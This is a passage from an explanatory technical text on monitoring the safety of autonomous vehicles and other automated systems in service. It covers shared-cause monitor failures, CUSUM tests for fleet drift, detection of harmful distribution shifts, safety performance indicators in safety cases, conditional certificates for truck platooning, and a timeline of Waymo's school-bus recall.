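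A function and its fail-safe can fail together because of a shared cause in the environment. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a slippery road, which impairs both the steering and the braking that should act as its fail-safe. A monitor may then detect the loss of steering immediately but be unable to prevent the collision. Using sensors that work on different principles removes some common causes of failure, but not all.

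A monitor and the system it checks can also fail together because they share data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a calibration fault can shift the measured position of objects while each sensor still appears healthy. Frozen or delayed frames can also corrupt the data before the software combines the sensors' outputs, so a monitor that uses the combined data inherits the errors. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in sensor data. That part of the software had no separately designed backup.

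Failures shared by perception and the driving policy don't always dominate the risk. In simulations in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), failures of the policy alone had the greatest influence on safety, because perception and the policy rarely failed on the same hazard. Perception failed with a probability between one in a million and one in 10,000. The policy, which included the safety monitors, failed on between one in a million and one in 100,000 of the hazards that the car had detected correctly and in time. But the modellers chose these rates, and perception that failed much more often, for instance in fog, could change the result.

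Littlewood and Rushby identify one case in which an assessor can multiply two separate figures. It requires a monitor so simple that its design may contain no dangerous fault at all:

probability of system failure ≤ p(controller fails) × p(monitor is imperfect)

The second figure is the probability that the monitor has any fault that could ever cause a critical failure, not its failure rate. The inequality holds even if an imperfect monitor fails every time the controller does. If the controller fails in one in 1,000 dangerous situations and the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails in at most one in 100,000. Retraining the controller changes the first figure but not the second, so the problem Terrosi and colleagues found does not arise.

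The idea came from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which pairs about 100,000 lines of software with a much simpler hard-wired system. Assessors have to estimate the chance of imperfection from formal proofs, tests and the simplicity of the design, and they may misjudge both figures for related reasons. The calculation also omits hardware failures. Few monitors that must recognise pedestrians in traffic could qualify, and the lidar monitor in the driving experiment missed about a quarter of hazards even at its best. A switch that cuts a warehouse robot's power when someone opens the gate to its work area is a more plausible candidate.

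## Detecting gradual loss of safety across a fleet

A system that performs well in tests can later become less safe without triggering an alarm. For example, the shuttle's minimum gap of 6 m is based on brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second. If wear reduces this to 4 m/s, the shuttle needs 5.6 m to stop, and the margin shrinks from 1 m to 0.4 m. The monitor still uses the original braking rate, so it finds no violation.

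Sensors age as lenses get scratched and lidars lose range. Cities move bus stops and repaint lanes, and a software release may handle some situations worse than the previous one. Even if the vehicles and streets stay the same, a change in how the fleet is used can raise its near-miss rate. Suppose a fleet has 0.5 near misses per million km by day and 3 by night. With 80% of its driving by day, the average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1 per million km. If a new contract raises the share of night driving to 60%, the average rises to 2, although the vehicles drive as well as before by day and by night.

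On-board checks can detect when glare blinds a camera for a few seconds, but a slow decline in safety may show up only in counts from many vehicles. The operator then has to decide when a rise in those counts is more than chance.

### The cumulative-sum test

Comparing each week's count with a fixed limit wastes evidence, because several slightly bad weeks in a row may never exceed the limit. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence from successive weeks. Ward, Dilillo and colleagues (2022), in *Poisson-FOCuS*, a paper on detecting gamma-ray bursts with small satellites, give a version for counts that they credit to Lucas:

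S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + x_n ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0))

Here x_n is the number of events in week n, λ0 is the normal weekly average, and λ1 is the raised average that the test should detect. The sum S starts at zero. Each week the test adds the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of that week's count at the raised rate divided by its probability at the normal rate. If the sum is negative, the test resets it to zero so that a long good period doesn't mask a later decline. The test raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold.

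Suppose a fleet drives one million km a week and normally has one near miss a week. To detect a doubling of that rate, the operator sets λ0 = 1 and λ1 = 2, so each near miss adds ln 2 = 0.693 to a running sum and each week subtracts 1. If three consecutive weeks have three, one and two near misses, the sum goes from 0 to 1.08, then 0.77, then 1.16.

At the normal rate, the sum tends to fall by 0.31 a week and stays near zero. If the rate doubles, the sum rises by an average of 2 × 0.693 − 1 = 0.386 a week and reaches a threshold of 5 after about 13 weeks. With this threshold, false alarms are on average at least e⁵ ≈ 148 weeks apart.

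Changes in more frequent events can be detected much faster. If the fleet normally brakes hard 100 times a week and this doubles to 200, the sum rises by an average of 200 × 0.693 − 100 = 38.6 in the first week. A count of 152 is enough to reach the threshold, and at the normal rate, the probability of that many events in a week is about one in a million.

That probability holds only if the weekly counts vary by chance alone. A week of icy roads could push hard braking above 152 without any lasting decline in safety. The operator can reduce such false alarms by adjusting λ0 each week for weather, distance driven and the share of night driving. But if the operator adjusts for night driving, the test no longer flags the extra near misses from the new contract. The adjusted test shows whether the vehicles are driving worse, so the operator needs a second, unadjusted test to show whether people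 face more risk.

Ward and colleagues warn that the test also loses power when the real increase is far from the one the operator assumed. If near misses rise by 40% instead of doubling, the sum in the example changes by 1.4 × 0.693 − 1 = −0.03 a week, so the test may take years to raise an alarm. A test set for a 40% rise would flag it after about 70 weeks. Ward and colleagues' algorithm tests for all possible increases at once, so the operator doesn't have to choose one, and it needs little enough computation to run on a satellite's computer.

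The normal rate may be uncertain too, especially for rare events. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, simulated tests that should have averaged at least 150 periods between false alarms. When they estimated the normal rate from past data and treated it as exact, 40% to 60% of the tests fell short of that target. For an event that occurred 0.1 times per period on average, the time between false alarms still varied widely from test to test even with 1,000 periods of past data (19 years of weekly counts). Their method sets a more cautious threshold to allow for the uncertainty. On records of chikungunya infections among travellers, a version that also used expert knowledge detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm.

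Reviewers may also correct the counts later by adding or removing events. In *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, which deals with adverse events in a monitored group, events added late can simply be counted in the next test, but removing events requires an adjustment to the alarm limit.

### What a precursor must share with the harm

Counting hard braking helps only if it rises when collisions become more likely. The link between the two is:

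collisions = precursors × probability that a precursor ends in a collision

If a fleet has 100 hard-braking events a week and 1% of them end in a collision, it averages one collision a week. A software release that makes the vehicles brake later might cut hard braking to 50 events a week but raise the share that end in a collision to 3%. The fleet would then average 1.5 collisions a week, but anyone tracking only hard braking as a precursor would think safety had improved.

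A useful precursor has to arise from the same causes as the harm, and the probability that it leads to harm has to stay roughly stable. Hard braking meets the first condition for collisions in which the vehicle reacts late, but not for those in which it never detects the pedestrian, because it then doesn't brake. For those, the operator needs a different precursor, such as missed pedestrians that reviewers find in recordings.

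Checking the second condition requires data on the harm itself. If 1,000 precursors have led to ten collisions, the true probability could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so a doubling would be hard to notice. The condition of safety barriers, the measures that keep a fault from becoming an accident, can provide further evidence. *Safety performance monitoring of autonomous marine systems* (2017) bases its indicators partly on barrier condition, using an autonomous underwater vehicle as its example. For the shuttle, the frequency of hard-braking events shows how often it needs its brakes in an emergency, and the deceleration measured in each event shows whether the brakes still work as assumed. A fall in deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s² would be visible long before it caused a collision.

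### The rule of three

The cumulative-sum test detects an increase, but an operator may also want to show that a serious event is rarer than some limit. If events occur independently at a rate r per km, the probability of driving N km without one is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN = 3. After N km without an event, the operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/N (the rule of three). The same calculation gave the limit of about 1 in 560 for the aircraft system that made 1,670 pull-ups without a failure.

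A fleet must drive about 300 million km without an event to show that its event rate is below one per 100 million km. At one million km a week, that takes almost six years. A single event raises the requirement to about 474 million km.

A fleet that meets the limit may still fail the test. If its true rate is one event per 200 million km, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 300 million km without an event. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock pointed out that such tests require impractical distances, and Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, cite their work as a reason to use other statistical evidence as well.

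### Why a software release weakens the record

The system must stay the same for all 300 million km to count as evidence about it. If the operator releases new software every six weeks, each version drives 6 million km. That distance can show only that the version's rate is below one per 2 million km, a limit 50 times too high.

To use the earlier record, the operator has to assume that the new version is no worse than the old one. That assumption may be wrong, since crashes rose in the monitored car in Terrosi and colleagues' driving simulation even though its controller had improved. The operator can compromise by giving older driving less weight. In an invented scheme of this kind, each release multiplies the weight of all earlier driving by w, so the weighted total can never exceed 6/(1 − w) million km.

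| Weight kept at each release | Most the record can ever count for | Lowest rate limit it can show |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 million km | one per 2 million km |
| 50% | 12 million km | one per 4 million km |
| 90% | 60 million km | one per 20 million km |
| 98% | 300 million km | one per 100 million km |

To approach the original target, the operator would have to treat each version as 98% equivalent to the one before. No statistical test can establish that figure, because it depends on what changed. Fixing a typo on the passenger display should not affect the collision record, but retraining the pedestrian detector could invalidate most of it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) therefore includes assessing and validating each change, and updating the safety case, in the work after deployment.

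Frequent releases also make a decline harder to trace. The test for near misses takes about 13 weeks to detect a doubling in their rate, and by then the fleet is on its third version. If the operator reset the test's running sum at each release, it would reach only about 2.3 in the six weeks between releases and usually raise no alarm. It is better to continue the sum across releases, although an alarm then shows only that the fleet has become less safe, not which version is responsible.

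Releasing new software to part of the fleet first helps show whether the software caused a change in safety, because the other vehicles provide a comparison under the same weather and traffic. If a tenth of the vehicles run the new version and together normally brake hard ten times a week, a test would detect a doubling in about two weeks. For near misses, which normally happen once every ten weeks in that group, the same test would take about two and a half years.

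Herd and colleagues mention another option, shadow mode, in which software runs on a vehicle without influencing what it does. Developers could use it to collect evidence about a new pedestrian detector before releasing it. Shadow mode is less informative for planning software, because other road users respond to what the vehicle does, not to what the new version would have done.

### Separating harmful from harmless shifts

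A method such as SafeML, which compares incoming data with the training data, may raise an alarm when a city replaces its street lamps, even if the shuttle's detector still finds pedestrians as well as before. An operator who retrained the detector after every such alarm would waste effort and needlessly weaken the safety record.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test for a rise in errors instead of a change in the data. They call a shift harmful if it raises the model's risk, meaning its average error on a chosen measure, by more than a set tolerance. The choice of measure matters for safety because a test based on overall accuracy may classify a shift as harmless even though the vehicle's detector now misses more nearby pedestrians.

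A conventional statistical test is unsuitable because it assumes the data will be checked only once, at a time fixed in advance. An operator who tests each week's data separately at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas showed the same problem with accumulating data. When they recomputed a standard bound with a 10% error rate as new observations arrived, the share of runs with a false alarm soon exceeded 10%.

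They use a confidence sequence instead, a bound that holds at every moment simultaneously with a chosen probability. The test has three parts:

1. From test data, compute an upper bound U on the model's original risk.
2. During operation, keep updating a lower bound L on the average risk so far.
3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

Suppose tests show that the shuttle's detector misses 4% of pedestrians, with an upper bound of 5%, and the operator tolerates an increase of 2 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the miss rate in operation exceeds 7%. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the operator checks. This guarantee holds even if conditions drift continuously, but it requires independent observations, and successive frames from one camera are not independent.

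Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and looked for a 10% rise in errors. Only moving the digits within the frame was consistently harmful, although to a person it looked like the mildest distortion. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs. The model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and only the thickest fog consistently made these sets miss the correct label too often. A person inspecting the images, or a detector of unfamiliar inputs, could easily have misjudged which shifts were more harmful.

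The average covers the whole period of operation, so the test responds slowly to a late decline. If the shuttle's detector misses 4% of pedestrians for a year and then 10%, the average takes another year to reach 7%. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of them does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, false alarms are on average at least 1/δ steps apart. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another change-detection method and shows that its expected delay is shorter for more harmful shifts.

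Some models keep adjusting themselves during operation, so there is no fixed version to test. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends the approach to this case by tracking the average risk across the whole sequence of models. An alarm then means the operating system as a whole has become worse, whichever version made the errors.

### Detection with few labels or none

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needs labels, the correct answers to compare with the model's outputs. The labels may arrive late, but someone has to provide them. Several newer methods try to reduce this work.

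Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to estimate the monitored model's errors. Because these estimates are inaccurate, the method uses them only to sort inputs into likely large and small errors. It raises an alarm if the share of likely large errors rises too far. Across thousands of artificial shifts in four data sets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, it detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Using the estimated errors directly in the original test detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false.

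The results were weaker for natural shifts. On US census data, models trained on one state's 2014 figures predicted incomes in other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, but only about 2% of its alarms were false.

The method's false-alarm guarantee assumes that the share of inputs that look difficult but that the model handles correctly does not rise during operation, and nobody can check this without labels. The more serious danger for a vehicle is that both models share a gap in their training data, as the networks in an ensemble can. The second model may then estimate a small error when the first has missed a pedestrian.

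*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) instead uses disagreement between versions of the same model. Its method, D3M, draws many slightly different versions of the model's last layer and finds the one that disagrees most with the model's normal output. It raises an alarm if that disagreement is higher than in 90% of samples of familiar data. This table gives the share of harmful shifts D3M detected with different numbers of unlabelled inputs.

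| Data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A new collection of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The rates for the heart-disease records varied widely between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 inputs. D3M did better at ignoring a harmless shift, raising few false alarms on hospital records from 2018 onwards, where the model's accuracy hardly changed. It also runs without the original training data, which would be useful on a vehicle with little storage.

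A small number of human labels can remove the need to assume anything about the quality of automatic ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to label most of the data and human labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose that, according to the automatic labels, the shuttle missed 3% of pedestrians in 15,000 recordings. In another 1,000 recordings, the automatic labels give a rate of 3.5%, but human reviewers find 5%. The corrected estimate is 3 + (5 − 3.5) = 4.5%. Poor automatic labels make this estimate less precise but don't bias it.

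Zhang and colleagues tested the method on photographs with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true error rate crossed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test using only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. The automatic labels therefore shortened the delay by a fifth, but the human labels mattered more, because a method without any labels raised no alarm during the experiment. Zhang and colleagues accepted a false-alarm probability of 25%, and a lower one would have lengthened the delay.

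These experiments used photographs, medical records and tables of numbers, so they don't show how long detection would take on a fleet. But they suggest that an operator should keep paying people to check a random sample of recordings, even if software can screen the rest.

### Failure rates by situation

Because averages can hide failures in rare situations, CUBICS, the method of Herd and colleagues, divides the operational design domain into situations such as "rain at night" and estimates the probability of failure in each. For r successes and s failures, it calculates:

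uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

estimated success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

With no data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. The estimate moves towards the observed rate as evidence accumulates. If the vehicle cannot identify the situation with certainty, CUBICS divides the evidence among the possible situations according to their probability. For instance, with an 80% probability of rain, one missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 failures in the rain and 0.2 in the dry.

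Herd and colleagues tested CUBICS on the object detector YOLOv12, using a public collection of driving images. The table shows how well the detector found people.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
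| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure looks precise but is a poor guide to performance in fog, where the detector missed 17 of 22 people. With so few observations, the true success rate in fog could plausibly be from 10% to 43%, or in a wider range if several of the people appeared in the same image. Even the upper end is well below the pooled figure. Herd and colleagues conclude that an operator could restrict driving in such conditions or collect more data in them first.

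CUBICS can also combine the situations into one figure, weighted by how often each occurs. For people, this gave the same 65.3% as pooling, but with 21 times the uncertainty, because the combined figure includes the uncertainty about rare situations. If a fleet moves to night work, the operator can recalculate the overall risk by updating the weights, before enough accidents have happened to measure it.

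Dividing the data leaves most situations with hardly any observations, since ten features with three values each produce 59,049 situations. The estimates also depend on correct weather labels. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labeled some clear-day results as fog, the detector appeared to perform better in fog than it actually did.

CUBICS's main weakness in detecting gradual decline is that it never discounts old evidence. Suppose the shuttle has detected 9,000 of 10,000 pedestrians in one situation, and a new release reduces the true rate from 90% to 70%. After 1,000 more pedestrians, the estimate is still 88%. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose giving old data less weight in future versions. An operator could also start new counts for each release, but that would leave even fewer observations per situation.

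### False alarms when many indicators are watched

A fleet operator may track 100 safety performance indicators, which are metrics tied to claims in its safety case. If each indicator has a cumulative-sum test with a threshold of 5, each test may raise a false alarm every 148 weeks on average. Together, the tests could produce two false alarms every three weeks, and staff might stop taking alarms seriously.

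The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the permitted false alarms among the indicators. For the cumulative-sum test, this means adding the logarithm of the number of indicators to the threshold. This keeps the average time between false alarms for the whole set at 148 weeks or more.

| Indicators | Threshold | Doubling of a once-a-week event | Doubling of a 100-a-week event |
|---|---|---|---|
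| 1 | 5.0 | 13 weeks | first week |
| 10 | 7.3 | 19 weeks | first week |
| 100 | 9.6 | 25 weeks | first week |
| 800 | 11.7 | 30 weeks | first week |

The correction adds little delay for frequent precursors, but it doubles the delay for rare events when the operator watches 100 indicators. An operator can reduce this delay for the most serious indicators by allowing them a larger share of the false alarms. If the five indicators closest to serious harm receive half of all false alarms, their threshold is 7.3 and a doubling of their event rate takes 19 weeks to detect. For the other 95, the delay rises only from 25 to about 27 weeks.

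Splitting indicators by situation can be worthwhile despite the higher threshold. Suppose the 100 weekly hard-braking events are spread evenly over eight situations, and the rate doubles in only one of them. The weekly total rises to 112.5, which a test for a doubling of the total will probably never flag. A separate test for that situation would detect the change in the third week, even with the threshold for 800 indicators.

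Dividing a map into many sections creates the same multiple-comparisons problem. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, gives the example of a team that reviews every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet around the clock. If incidents cluster unexpectedly on a stretch of road, preset criteria require an immediate shutdown there. But if 1,000 road sections average one manoeuvre each, about four will have five or more by chance. Keeping the system off on those four sections for a few days while the team examines the recordings may be acceptable, since other roads are unaffected and the recordings can show whether the manoeuvres had a common cause.

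## Safety indicators and the safety case

A statistical test can detect that the shuttle's brakes have weakened, but it can't identify which reasons for calling the shuttle safe depended on the brakes. Engineers record those reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. If they link each indicator to the part of the argument it bears on, they also know what to reconsider when an alarm goes off.

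### The parts of a safety case

This table shows a small piece of a safety case for the shuttle. The numbers of trials are invented.

| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that can be true or false | The shuttle stops before it hits a pedestrian standing in its path |
| Argument | The reasoning that connects the claim to smaller claims and to evidence | It does so if it detects the pedestrian at least 6 m ahead and needs at most 5 m to stop |
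| Evidence | Test results, calculations or records | 2,000 detection trials and 300 braking trials |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes for granted | Brakes in service work as well as the brakes in the trials |

If the brakes wear, the results of the 300 trials are still correct, but they no longer support the claim because the assumption has failed.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the most general claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The higher a claim is in the tree, the more serious its failure tends to be. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that claims near the bottom may fail fairly often without causing harm, because margins and other safeguards usually contain the problem. Failures of the top claim are associated with accidents and losses.

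### What makes a measure a safety performance indicator

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to check the safety case against measurements called safety performance indicators (SPIs). The standard first described these loosely, as performance metrics related to safety. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, observed that people were applying the name to measures that had little to do with safety. They proposed a narrower definition, which the standard now uses. It has five parts:

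- **Metric.** The indicator needs a value to track, such as incidents per million km or maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs.
- **Evidence.** The value has to come from measurement, not from a theoretical calculation.
- **Threshold.** Comparing the value with a threshold gives a result of true or false.
- **Claim.** A true result supports a particular claim, and a false result means the claim has failed.
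- **Safety case.** The claim has to be part of the safety case.

A measure without a threshold or a claim is therefore not an SPI. Koopman and Kane call all other measures key performance indicators. Here is the test applied to the shuttle, with invented thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold | Claim | SPI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration in corners | at most 1.5 m/s² | none (it concerns comfort) | no |
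| Pedestrians the camera misses | none | The shuttle detects pedestrians in time | no |
| Pedestrians the camera misses | at most 4% | The shuttle detects pedestrians in time | yes |
| Deceleration in hard stops | at least 5 m/s² | The shuttle needs at most 5 m to stop | yes |

The camera's miss rate needs a threshold because the number means little without context. A miss rate of 4% may be acceptable if a lidar detects most of the pedestrians the camera misses, but far too high if the camera is the only sensor.

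If standing passengers fell over in corners, engineers could add a claim to the safety case that the shuttle's motion does not injure passengers, and the acceleration limit in the first row would become an SPI. Because Koopman and Kane define anything outside the safety case as unrelated to safety, an operator who forgets a hazard will also classify its warning signs as performance measures.

An on-board monitor checks whether one vehicle meets a criterion now and can trigger a stop, whereas an SPI shows whether a claim still holds, and often no single vehicle can act on the result. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million km. When a vehicle has such an incident, its monitor should respond immediately, but the claim may still be true. Only the whole fleet's history can show whether the incident was within the allowed rate or part of a trend. The statistical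 tests in the previous section address this question.

SPIs can also include measures taken before release, such as the number of serious defects per thousand lines of code. In aviation, where the term is older, it refers only to measures taken during operation.

A false SPI result is more informative than a true one. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim may fail while its SPI stays true, because an indicator usually captures only some of the ways the claim can fail. For example, the shuttle's brakes may meet their threshold in every recorded stop and still fail the first time the road is icy.

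### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators count harm, such as collisions, and leading indicators count its precursors, such as unexpected activations of a fallback. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 does not accept a safety case that relies on lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends using leading indicators to predict the level of harm, and correcting those indicators when the lagging indicators differ from the prediction.

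Marine systems show why lagging indicators are not enough. An operator may own only a few autonomous underwater vehicles, so it can go years without a loss and then lose a vehicle, and all the data it has collected, to a single fault. *Safety performance monitoring of autonomous marine systems* combines two existing methods for choosing indicators. One, called dual assurance, pairs a leading and a lagging indicator for each safety barrier. In the other, the indicators are early signs that an organisation is losing its ability to cope with surprises.

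Suppose an underwater vehicle can drop a weight to float to the surface in an emergency. A lagging indicator would be the number of vehicles lost because the weight did not drop. A leading indicator would be the share of tests before a dive in which the release mechanism sticks. If it sticks in three of 40 tests, the crew has a reason to act before losing a vehicle. (The weight and the numbers are an invented illustration.)

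### Searching the argument for what could fail

Engineers often choose indicators by judgement, or use whatever data the system already records. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, at the University of York, propose deriving them from the safety case instead. Engineers ask what could happen in operation to defeat each element of the safety case's argument. They write the answer as a challenge, a statement that would undermine the element if it became true. They then decide what evidence would show that the statement had become true, how to monitor for that evidence, and what value should trigger a review.

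For example, two claims in the argument lead to monitors that an engineer thinking only about sensor readings would miss. The first claim is that the test vehicle represents the vehicles in service. It could be challenged if someone has changed the vehicles since the tests. Change reports would provide evidence of this, so the monitor is a procedure in which workshops report every new sensor or processor. The second claim is that developers followed a sound process for the object detection software. This claim may not apply to a vehicle running an unapproved version, so the operator monitors version numbers.

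A trigger starts an investigation. If the fleet misses more pedestrians than expected from testing, the detector may be worse than it seemed, the streets may differ from those in the tests, or the trigger may be badly set. Engineers may have a rebuttal, such as evidence that another sensor detected the pedestrians the first one missed, or that the misses came from a very unusual condition. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want the rebuttal added to the argument, where later reviewers can question it. If engineers have no rebuttal, the operator has to act, and the safety case must state any temporary restriction at the top.

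This is consistent with the rule that a false SPI means the claim has failed, if engineers attach the indicator to the right claim. A miss rate 10% above the test result defeats the claim that the detector performs as it did in testing, but not the more general claim that it performs well enough to be safe.

The method's main advantage is that every indicator has a documented reason. Its main limitation is that it finds only challenges that engineers can foresee, and only to elements that the argument contains. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrated the method with a simplified road vehicle and left it to future research to test whether the resulting monitors work in operation.

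### Indicators for the indicators

The use of safety performance indicators (SPIs) relies on an argument that can itself fail. Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom worked for companies in the Volkswagen group, set out this argument. Its top claim is that the SPIs keep the safety case valid throughout the system's life. Three claims support it: engineers have defined enough SPIs, they collect and analyse violations in time, and they respond effectively.

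The researchers then challenge these claims and propose "meta-SPIs" to detect when a challenge has become true. These are five of the eight:

| What happens | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| An accident occurs, but no lower-level SPI was false beforehand | The SPIs give no early warning |
| An SPI is violated again before engineers finish analysing the last violation | The safety team cannot keep up |
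| Engineers find no conclusive cause for a violation | The system records too little data |
| Violations continue after a fix | The fix was ineffective |
| Violations continue after the operator restricts the system's use | The restriction should be tighter, or the fleet should stop |

Software updates make both kinds of indicator harder to interpret. UL 4600 therefore requires developers to record which version of the system each measurement came from, and to consider with each update whether the SPIs need to change too. Continued violations also need to be counted carefully, because a fix that prevents nine in ten would still trigger the indicator in the fourth row of the table. Ratiu and colleagues had not yet tried the meta-SPIs on a real fleet.

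### From a failed claim to a change in risk

A false SPI shows which claim has failed, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) connect indicators to a risk model as well as to the argument, to detect practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safeguards to improve service. Each relaxation looks harmless because nothing goes wrong at first, but the system ends up running at a higher risk than anyone approved. They use "dynamic assurance" to mean maintaining justified confidence during operation that the risk still matches the approved level.

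The example is an aircraft that taxis by using a camera to follow the runway's centreline. One cause of danger is that the camera can't see the centreline. One safeguard switches off the camera-based perception when it becomes unreliable, and another applies emergency braking if the aircraft has strayed too far. The model uses the probability of each cause and the probability that each safeguard works to calculate the probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway.

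In flight tests, the switch-off worked 24 times out of 32. The aircraft then enters service, and to free the runway sooner, the operator lets it stray farther before the perception switches off. In ten taxi operations, the safeguard fails four times by its original standard. Denney and Pai add the new counts to the old ones:

| Estimate | Before service | After ten operations |
|---|---|---|
| The switch-off works | 24/32 = 75% | 30/42 = 71% |
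| The centreline is obscured | 10/200 = 5% | 14/210 = 6.7% |
| The aircraft runs off the side | 0.0016% | 0.0024% |

The probability of running off the side rises by 49% but remains "low" on the risk scale commonly used in aviation, so the category alone doesn't show the change. If the operator also delays the emergency braking, the probability rises to 15 times its original value and exceeds the safety target, perhaps without any accident occurring.

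The calculation depends on counting failures by the original standard. If the operator relaxed the definition of a failure along with the safeguard, the four failures might go unrecorded and the drift undetected.

The numbers are illustrative, and a real operator would need more data. Denney and Pai set the indicator to allow at most two failures in ten operations. A safeguard that still failed a quarter of the time, as it did in the tests, would exceed that limit in 47% of samples of ten operations. Denney and Pai also count all ten operations as trials of the switch-off but only four as cases of an obscured centreline. If the six successes were also responses to an obscured centreline, the risk rose by more than 49%.

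Denney and Pai require an indicator for every measurable quantity in the argument, and they require each indicator to be linked to part of the argument, so that the measurements and the argument stay consistent. Their software marks each indicator red or green beside the claims and safeguards it concerns. When an indicator turns red, engineers can restore the safeguard or change the claim and show that the new level of risk is acceptable. Changing the claim is legitimate because some safeguards may be stricter than necessary.

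### Certificates completed on the road

Some safety claims cannot be settled before release because they depend on another machine. In truck platooning, one truck follows another closely to reduce air resistance and save fuel. The two trucks may come from different manufacturers, and neither manufacturer can prove the gap is safe without knowing how the other truck brakes.

*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with conditional safety certificates. Before release, engineers write and certify several versions of the safety argument, each offering a guarantee that holds if certain demands are met. On the road, the trucks check whether each one's guarantees satisfy the other's demands, and monitor the remaining conditions, such as the state of the radio link. They can then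 use the best version whose conditions all hold.

In the example, a person drives the leading truck and software controls the speed of the follower. The safe gap is:

d = v_F ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_F + aρ)² / (2b_F) − v_L² / (2b_L)

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, ρ is the follower's reaction time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The follower can always brake at b_F or harder, and the leader never brakes harder than b_L. The first three terms give the distance the follower needs to stop, and the last gives the leader's shortest stopping distance.

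Suppose both trucks travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 1 m/s² and b_L = 6 m/s². The other values in this table are also invented.

| Radio link | Follower's load | Reaction time | Follower's braking | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Light | 0.2 s | 5 m/s² | 11 m |
| Good | Heavy | 0.2 s | 4 m/s² | 22 m |
| Poor | Light | 1 s | 5 m/s² | 31 m |
| Poor | Heavy | 1 s | 4 m/s² | 42 m |

A certificate fixed before release would have to be based on the worst conditions in the table, so the trucks would always stay 42 m apart and save less fuel. A conditional certificate allows an 11 m gap while the link is good and the load is light, and requires a larger one as soon as the link degrades or the load gets heavier.

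On the road, the trucks select from safety arguments that people have already checked, so the method covers only the variations that engineers foresaw. It also relies on correct information about current conditions. If the follower's estimate of its own load is too low, it will set a gap that is too short, and the certificate will still appear valid.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

One claim about Waymo's driverless taxis, for example, which run in several US cities, failed in service. The claim was that a Waymo car stops for a school bus showing its stop signals and stays stopped until the signals are off. These signals are flashing red lights and a stop sign on an extending arm, which the bus uses when it stops to let children on or off.

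| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software version that introduces the fault |
| 22 September | The first known violation occurs |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves a fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 20 November | The Austin school district counts 19 violations |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 vehicles |
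| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 |

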